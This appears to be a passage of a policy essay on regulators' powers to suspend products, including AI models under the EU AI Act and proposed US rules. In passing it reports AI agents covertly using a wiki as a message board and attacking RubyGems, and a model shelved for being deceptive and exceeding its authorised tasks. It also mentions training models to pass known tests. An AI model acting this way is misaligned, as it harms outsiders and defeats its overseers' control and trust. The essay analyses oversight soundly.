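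The California cases fit this explanation, since the DMV restricted Waymo much faster than it suspended Cruise, though Cruise's silence accounts for some of the difference. The DeepSeek cases fit it least well. Italy acted against the whole service within two days, while South Korea took 15 days to get a narrower pause, probably because DeepSeek was willing to negotiate there.

Finally, regulators might hesitate when a stop is expensive, and economists have argued that this can be sensible. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) analyzes activities that are costly to undo but whose effects become clear only after they begin. It identifies conditions in which a regulator should promise in advance not to reopen its decision. Cost also helps explain why the NRC let Davis-Besse run for seven more weeks, and why the government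 could act so abruptly against the three-day-old Fable 5.

Makena is the clearest exception. Patients would have lost little from the drug's removal if it did not work, but the FDA took two and a half years to remove it. The agency was even slower with decongestant pills containing phenylephrine. According to Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs*, it announced plans to end their approval in November 2024, half a century after a panel had accepted them on weak evidence. The article argues that the FDA acts quickly on dangerous drugs but slowly on ineffective ones, partly because it depends on drug companies for data and funding. Makena suggests a simpler reason, which is that the company could demand a hearing, so removal was a heavy burden for the FDA even though patients had little to lose.

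Visible harm explains more of the cases than the other three factors. But 18 cases are too few to separate the factors, especially because they overlap. The door plug failure, for example, was visible, but it also affected only some airplanes, and the plugs were quick to inspect.

The cases are also a biased sample. Most are American, and nearly all ended in a stop. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies have permits to test self-driving cars in California with a safety driver, and only Cruise has lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. The table includes none of the companies that the DMV took no action against, so it cannot show how often visible problems led to no action. The table can show that a factor is not always necessary, but not how much each factor matters.

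### Why regulators hesitate

Carpenter attributed delay to agencies protecting their reputations. Like the FDA scientist David Graham, he argued that the office that approves a drug has the least reason to revisit its own decision. He cited John Nestor, an FDA medical reviewer who told Congress in 1963 that colleagues met such questions with "indifference, disapproval, or even hostility". Carpenter admitted that the effect of reputation was "certainly difficult to prove".

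If he is right, regulators that approved a product should be slower to stop it than regulators that did not. Some cases fit this pattern. Italy's data protection authority, Malaysia's communications regulator and the US Commerce Department had not licensed the AI systems they acted against, and all three acted within about two weeks. The FAA, which had certified the 737 MAX, grounded it later than countries that had relied on the FAA's judgment. But the FAA had also certified the MAX 9, which it grounded in a day, and the FDA suspended Ixchiq only 16 days after approving a new label for it. Regulators that never issued a permit also have fewer procedures to follow when they stop a product, which could explain their speed equally well.

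In *Power to the People or to the Professionals?*, a review of Carpenter's later book on the FDA, Melnick (2011) called the reputation theory "somewhat underdeveloped" and doubted that it could explain why the agency's power had declined. Another problem is that concern for reputation can explain almost any decision, since an agency may act quickly to protect its name as a guardian of the public or wait to protect its name for scientific care.

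Melnick accepted that the FDA's drug reviewers were reluctant to admit mistakes, and wrote that they preferred changing a drug's label to recalling the drug. Milder powers, such as label changes and restrictions, can protect people sooner, but they can also let an agency avoid a stop that the evidence justifies.

Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for 15 years, also reviewed Carpenter's book in *Drug Kingpin* (Issues in Science and Technology). He argued that regulators are too cautious and tend to delay or reject new products, because approving a harmful drug can end an official's career, while delaying a good one attracts little attention.

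Miller's argument is about approval, but the incentives change once people are using a product. Patients who lose a drug know it and can protest, as the Duchenne families did, while people harmed by a drug like Vioxx may never learn the cause. The same fear of blame can therefore make officials slow both to approve a product and to stop it.

Publicity can change that calculation. *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement* (Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2013) examined how long two FDA divisions took to issue warning letters. The divisions acted faster when press coverage of the agency's consumer protection work was more critical, and more slowly when it was more favorable. This effect appeared only when coverage was fairly intense. A warning letter is much less drastic than a suspension, so the result may not apply to suspensions. But it is consistent with the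 timing of the FDA's request in the Elevidys case, which came on the day the third death became public.

### Three information problems

Some operators withhold what they know from the regulator, as Cruise did. The remedy is to give regulators direct access to raw records, send those records to more than one agency, and punish withholding severely enough to deter it. Cruise's penalties of about $2.1 million were probably too small to deter a company owned by General Motors.

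Sometimes the operator is as unaware of a danger as the regulator. FirstEnergy had missed the hole in its reactor, and Anthropic's testers had not found the bypass that Amazon found. Penalties for concealment cannot solve this problem, because someone has to look for a danger before the operator can report it.

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, use a mathematical model to ask whether the company or the regulator should do most of the searching for harm. In the model, a company can search before launch, but this takes resources away from developing the product. The regulator can search only after launch. The economists conclude that whoever needs fewer resources to search should do most of it. They suggest this would be regulators in aerospace, where evaluation methods are well established, and companies in digital platforms, which outsiders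 find hard to assess.

They also find that rules which lead regulators to good decisions after launch can give companies no reason to look for dangers before launch. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows products whose dangers are unknown, so a company that finds a danger only exposes itself to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products whose dangers are unknown, but the fine for a known danger takes all the company's profit. Capping fines for the most dangerous products would give companies a reason to look. However, the model assumes that companies cannot easily modify their products. Waymo can repair its software, so it gains more from finding a fault early than the model implies.

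A limited trial can also reveal unknown dangers. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that regulators decide whether an AI system can be released immediately or needs a controlled trial first, and then use the trial results to release or withdraw it. Stopping a system during a trial is also less disruptive, because few people depend on it.

In other cases the regulator has the evidence but misreads it, as the FAA did with its own forecast of 737 MAX crashes and the FDA did with the Vioxx trials. More reporting would not have solved either problem. Regulators need people who regularly combine the evidence, and who record which assumptions a decision depends on and what would disprove them.

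They also need enough staff for this work. *Why are there deadly drugs?* reports that one drug agency devotes over three times as much money and three times as many people to approvals as to safety. Onakpoya and colleagues note that some critics would give the task to reviewers independent of the FDA, while others would strengthen the agency's own monitoring. Independent reviewers would have no past approval to defend, but David Graham's experience with Vioxx suggests that they would also need the power to act on what they find.

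At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy misdescribed its inspections, nobody had seen the hole in the reactor vessel head, and NRC officials did not consult their own inspectors at the plant. Punishing the company corrected only the first of these problems.

### A rule for stopping under uncertainty

Suppose a regulator suspects a serious defect and needs several weeks to investigate. Let *p* be the probability that the defect exists, *H* the harm it would be expected to cause during those weeks, and *C* the cost of stopping the system for the same period. If the system keeps running, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. A stop costs *C* whether or not the defect exists. The regulator should therefore stop the system when

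*p* × *H* > *C*.

Dividing by *H* gives a threshold: stop when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

Suppose a regulator suspects that a hypothetical robotaxi fleet has a defect. If it does, the expected harm during the investigation is $100 million, including a monetary value for deaths and injuries. Stopping the fleet costs $20 million. The regulator should stop it if the probability of the defect is above 20%.

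Suppose the regulator can instead bar the cars from freeways, which would prevent 80% of the harm and cost only $5 million. The table gives the total expected loss from each choice, in millions of dollars.

| Probability of a defect | Do nothing | Bar from freeways | Stop the fleet | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 6 | 20 | Do nothing |
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 20 | Bar from freeways |
| 50% | 50 | 15 | 20 | Bar from freeways |
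| 90% | 90 | 23 | 20 | Stop the fleet |

The restriction becomes worthwhile at a probability of about 6%, and a full stop is better than the restriction only above 75%. A regulator that can restrict should therefore act on weaker evidence than one that can only order a full stop, but should require stronger evidence before ordering a full stop.

This depends on the restriction matching the danger. If keeping the cars off freeways prevented only 20% of the harm, it would never be the best choice, however likely the defect was.

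If the harm from continued operation and the cost of a suspension both grow steadily, doubling the length of the investigation doubles both and leaves the threshold for suspending unchanged. But some costs are fixed, such as those of shutting down and restarting a reactor, and they make a short suspension relatively expensive.

The rule also leaves out what a regulator can learn by letting the system run. In the economic model in *Regulation with Experimentation*, people keep learning about an activity while it continues, and withdrawal comes once enough bad news accumulates. The chance to learn is a reason to wait if the harm is small and the evidence arrives quickly, but a weak one if tests can supply the same evidence, as when Waymo drives on freeways with a specialist at the wheel.

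### Objections to the rule

Regulators rarely know the probability of a defect. At Davis-Besse, the highest estimate of the chance of a broken nozzle was about 13 times the lowest. An operator that supplies the figures can also choose assumptions that favor its own case.

But a regulator only has to judge which side of a threshold the probability is on. In the robotaxi example, barring the cars from freeways is the best choice whether the probability is 10% or 70%, so officials who disagree that widely should still agree on what to do. If the plausible range crosses a threshold, the rule gives no clear answer, and the regulator has to decide which error it would rather make.

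Figueroa and colleagues would let regulators ban a product without proof of harm only if the expected harm is very large. They assume that regulators care about consumers but ignore companies' profits, and so would ban products too often. That assumption fits some agencies better than others. The NRC's Inspector General found the opposite bias in the NRC's handling of Davis-Besse, and a rule that limits bans without proof would make such an agency even slower to act.

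Another objection is that the rule could benefit some people by putting others at risk. It would let a fleet keep running if passengers gained slightly more than road crews were expected to lose, even though the crews never agreed to the risk. Stopping Elevidys raised the opposite problem, because the patients at risk were also the ones who would lose the treatment, and many of them wanted to take the risk.

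A regulator can give extra weight to harm that falls on people who did not choose it. If a full stop were the only option in the robotaxi example and all the harm fell on road crews, counting that harm double would lower the threshold for a stop from 20% to 10%. How much extra weight to give is an ethical decision that can't be derived from the formula. But the regulator can at least list each group's expected losses separately, so that the people who bear the risk can see how it weighed their interests.

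## Powers to suspend AI systems, and what makes AI different

Weighing the harm a suspension would cause against the danger of waiting is useful only if a regulator has the power to suspend. For AI, that power is spread across laws with very different purposes. Among European and US laws, only the EU's AI Act expressly lets a government take a general-purpose AI model off the market.

| Authority | What it can stop | Main limit |
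|---|---|---|
| European Commission | A general-purpose model, throughout the EU | Has had the power only since August 2026 |
| National authorities in the EU | A particular AI system | The duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 |
| Privacy and communications regulators | A chatbot in their own country | They must rely on laws about data or content |
| US Commerce Department | Foreign access to a model | Critics dispute that remote use is an export |
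| California's DMV | Driverless cars, wholly or in part | Covers one use of AI |
| California and New York, under their frontier AI laws | Nothing | They can only seek penalties |

### The European Union's two routes

The AI Act treats AI *systems*, the finished products, separately from the *models* inside them. A system is high-risk if it helps to make decisions in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit or policing, or if it performs a safety function in a product such as a medical device. As Orrick (2024) explains, national market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. Under Article 79 of the Act, they proceed in four steps:

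1. An authority that suspects a system of endangering health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates it.
2. If the system breaks the Act, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, and allows at most 15 working days.
3. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country.
4. Other countries and the Commission have three months to object. If none does, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act too.

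An authority may need information about the model inside a system but be unable to get it from the company. Before the latest amendments, *Article 75, EU AI Act* let the authority ask the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI. The office had up to 30 days to supply the information it considered relevant.

Regulators can make little use of this route yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026. The duties for uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

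The Commission itself enforces the Act for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the amendments did not delay them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how these powers escalate. The AI Office can demand documents. If those are insufficient, or if a panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including the source code. After that, the Commission can require changes or, in an extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

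The law does not clearly make every step compulsory. The European Commission's *Article 93* requires an evaluation to have raised "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission requests measures to reduce a systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most capable models). It requires only that a request for a restriction, withdrawal or recall be "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. If the company offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

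The company also has a right to be heard. A recital of the Act, reproduced by Springlex, gives model developers the procedural rights in an older product safety regulation. That regulation requires the authority to state its grounds and normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency, the authority can act first and hear the company afterward, as American regulators can.

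Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" measures, but it can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion. The Commission still depends on the company to stop the model, because the model runs on servers the company controls, which may be outside Europe.

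On 11 September 2026 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility of using these powers, saying that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about OpenAI's *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Six days earlier OpenAI had confirmed that some of its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. On the day Regnier spoke, researchers described a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

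The Commission had apparently not ordered a restriction or recall by early December, and it may lack the staff to justify one quickly. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Around the start of September, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*), or about one for each member of that unit. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

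### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. California allows 15 days for a report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. California also requires companies to summarize the risks from models they use internally. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $3 million for repeated violations.

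Neither law provides for suspension. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes both as transparency laws. A developer that found an alarming risk, disclosed it accurately and released the model anyway might break neither law, as long as it followed its own framework. The state could penalize false statements about the risk, but the risk itself would not be grounds for taking the model offline.

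### The 2026 proposals

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal rules in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that OpenAI's plan was most specific about *preemption*, the replacement of state laws by a federal one. The plan was much vaguer about how to measure danger, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing. Without those details, an agency with the power to stop a model would not know when to use that power.

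Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block dangerous deployments, following the example of the Federal Aviation Administration. Amodei wrote that unsafe releases should be "blocked or reversed", which covers refusing a permit and suspending one. The rules in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, by developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The government could act on four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse.

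In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. According to Mills, the bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. One violation lasting a year could cost up to about $91 million, roughly a hundredth of the maximum EU fine for Alphabet.

Amodei went further on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarized what he wants in federal law:

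- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company, with access much like an employee's.
- A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
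- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days for itself. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) credits Reuters with reporting this difference. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

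The power to block training is the largest departure from existing practice. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, says that testing and pacing rules together come close to a "license to train", since an agency could stop a model before it existed. Almost every suspension described so far involved a product already in use, so regulators had at least some evidence of how it behaved. Before a model is trained, they would have only forecasts and results from earlier models.

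OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day, calling for shared limits on AI's capabilities that would rise only as companies proved their safeguards. According to Parekh, the essay didn't name a government body to enforce the limits. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to prioritize AI legislation. But Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation.

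### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the White House adviser who defended the June order against Anthropic, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). A large company can gain from costly rules if they hurt smaller competitors more. Sacks had argued in September that developers must make their technology safe, and told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

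The thresholds in Anthropic's June plan weaken the charge, because they would exempt most start-ups. A compulsory wait would also slow whichever company was ahead. But a company growing towards the thresholds would face costs that Anthropic has already absorbed by hosting outside evaluators. Some supporters of regulation share part of Sacks's worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump foolish for saying that no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

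The FAA's history suggests that regulatory capture is most likely in testing. The FAA had delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing's own employees, so Boeing did not need to write aviation law in its favor. Amodei's plan would let licensed private organizations test models. If developers could choose and pay these testers, those that often found problems would lose business. The government could reduce this risk by assigning testers to companies and paying the testers from a common levy.

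The government could still stop models if the plan were rejected. The June order showed that it could already do so under export law, without publishing its evidence or stating the conditions for lifting the order. Amodei wants a defined administrative process, which would limit officials as well as companies, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

### What a stop can reach

A company that runs a model on its own or rented servers can switch it off for everyone within hours, as Anthropic did in June. It can also restore the model quickly, whereas a reactor takes a long time to restart. A short suspension therefore causes relatively little disruption, so a regulator can reasonably act on weaker evidence if it reviews the decision within days.

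Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can stop offering the download, but people who already have the file can keep using it, pass it on or change it, including by training the model further to remove safeguards. The EU's power to recall a model would therefore do little once copies had spread. For these models, as for an irreversible gene therapy like Elevidys, the important decision comes before release. A recall would also do little about stolen weights, and Anthropic gave the risk of theft as one reason for delaying its next model.

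Customers may also have built their own products around a model. If it is suspended, a hospital or software company can lose an important service overnight because of a fault that never affected it. Cornelißen advises developers in Europe to write their software so that they can switch models by changing settings, and advises project managers to rehearse a switch to a second supplier. Regulators could require operators of essential services to have such a plan. Suspensions would then be less disruptive, and regulators less reluctant to order them.

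An earlier version of the model can sometimes be used in its place, as when an older Claude model handles a request that Fable 5's safeguards block. A regulator could order a company to return to the previous version, an option the FAA did not have for 737 MAXs already built. This works if the danger came from a new ability or a recent change in training, but not if the older model has the same fault or weaker safeguards that people have already learned to defeat.

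If a rival offers the same ability, stopping one model may only send its users elsewhere. The rule in the previous section was to stop a system when the probability of a defect, *p*, exceeds *C*/*H*, the cost of stopping divided by the harm if the defect exists. Let *a* be the share of the harm that would move to other models, and *b* the share of the cost that customers would avoid by switching. The rule becomes

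*p* > *C*(1 − *b*) / *H*(1 − *a*).

If *a* and *b* are equal, the threshold stays the same, because the benefit and cost of the stop fall by the same proportion. But attackers may switch models more easily than businesses that have built software around one, which would raise the threshold. For example, if the original threshold is 20%, and 80% of the harm but only half of the cost would move to other models, the new threshold is 50%. In that case, a regulator should usually act against every model with the dangerous ability or against none of them.

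A model that a company uses only internally has no outside customers to complain about it, but it can still cause harm, for example by attacking other computers or helping to build a more dangerous successor. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that such models may fall under the AI Act even if the company never releases them. But regulators would first have to know that the model exists. Even an attack on outsiders can go unnoticed for a long time. About four months passed between the attack on RubyGems and the researchers' account of it.

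### How regulators could find out

In the earlier cases, operators withheld what they knew, nobody had looked for the danger, or regulators misread evidence they already had. Incident reports help mainly with the first problem. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI filed a report about the Austrian wiki, but Regnier would not say when. Cornelißen cites The Next Web's report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before confirming it publicly. A fixed deadline, like those in California and New York, makes it easier to prove that a report was late. It does not help if the company fails to notice the incident or decides that it isn't serious.

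Outside evaluators can look for dangers a company has missed. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it said each would work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI could redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

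There can be good reasons to redact or delay a report on an AI model. Details of how to bypass the model's safeguards could help attackers, and a short delay lets the company fix the problem before publication. But a redaction could also remove the fact that would justify a suspension, and readers could not tell how important the missing passage was. Giving a regulator the full text would solve this without publishing dangerous details.

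Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners work for a government supervisor that can penalize the bank. METR's staff have access because Anthropic agreed to it. Amodei's plan would make access compulsory for all frontier companies. Even then, the evaluators' findings would matter only if someone with the power to act listened to them. At Davis-Besse, the officials who let the reactor run apparently never consulted the NRC's own inspectors at the plant.

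Employees may learn of a danger before any evaluator does. SB 53 protects staff whose work concerns serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act.

Legal protection will not always be enough to get people to report. Many people at Cruise knew its car had dragged a pedestrian, but several believed the DMV had seen the full video. People who think the regulator already knows have no reason to report. A regulator could avoid some of this confusion by sending the company a written summary of what it has been told and asking named engineers to correct it.

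### A company that stopped itself

OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

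This voluntary pause came before any customer depended on the model, which is the best time for one. By contrast, about two million patients were taking Vioxx when Merck withdrew it, soon after learning the APPROVe results. OpenAI also had better evidence than a regulator could have obtained quickly. The case supports Sacks's view to some extent, because a developer found a problem in its own product and accepted a commercial loss without being ordered to.

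But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided when a later model was good enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies generally leave themselves this freedom. Most of the frameworks it examined use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision. Several also measure risk relative to competitors, so one company's lower standard could give others a reason to lower theirs.

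A delay of a month or two also tests a company's resolve less than an indefinite delay would. OpenAI might behave differently if a rival were about to overtake it or if no replacement were nearly ready. The public cannot learn how firm the standard is from one case in which a new model soon followed. Outsiders could check more if OpenAI published the failed results alongside GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the same tests.

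### Designing a suspension power

A law could let regulators impose graded restrictions, as California now can on robotaxis. An agency might limit a model to vetted users, block one kind of request, cap the number of agents running at once or bar the model from AI research. The main objection is that many of these restrictions rely on the same safeguards whose failure caused the problem. A robotaxi barred from freeways can't hit a freeway road crew, but a chatbot required to refuse questions about hacking may still answer a cleverly worded one. If a model ignores the limits of its tasks, as GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did, telling it to stay within narrower limits offers little protection.

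The objection is much weaker against restrictions that don't depend on the model's behavior. A company can close user accounts, cut a model's connection to the internet or reduce the number of servers running it. Regulators should prefer these measures, and order a full stop if the only alternative is an instruction the model might not follow.

Suspension orders could also state the conditions for returning to service. Without them, a company does not know what to fix, and officials can prolong a suspension for reasons unrelated to safety. But regulators often don't understand the fault when they issue the order. If the FAA had promised in March 2019 to lift the 737 MAX's grounding once Boeing corrected MCAS, it might have had to break that promise or clear an airplane that still had the other faults regulators later found. Stated conditions pose a further problem for AI, because a developer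 can train a model to pass a known test without removing the underlying weakness.

A regulator can address much of this by stating what the company must demonstrate instead of naming a particular repair. It could require evidence that a model resists a whole class of attacks, and have independent testers use examples the developer has not seen. It should also set a date for reviewing the order and give written reasons for any new condition. Companies would still face some uncertainty, but less than Anthropic faced in June.

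A *duty of candour* would require companies to disclose important safety facts without being asked. Cruise's defenders could argue about which video the DMV had seen, but under this duty the answer would not have mattered. However, a broad duty with heavy penalties can make it safer for a company not to test for a danger, because it then has nothing to disclose, as the economic model by Figueroa and colleagues suggests. Cautious lawyers might also report every minor anomaly to regulators, which would overwhelm an office of 36 people.

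The duty should therefore come with compulsory testing and much lower penalties for problems that a company reports promptly. It should cover facts that could reasonably change a decision about whether the system may keep running. Some cases will be hard to judge, but Cruise's was not, because before the company briefed the DMV, one of its lawyers had recognized that the car's second movement was important.
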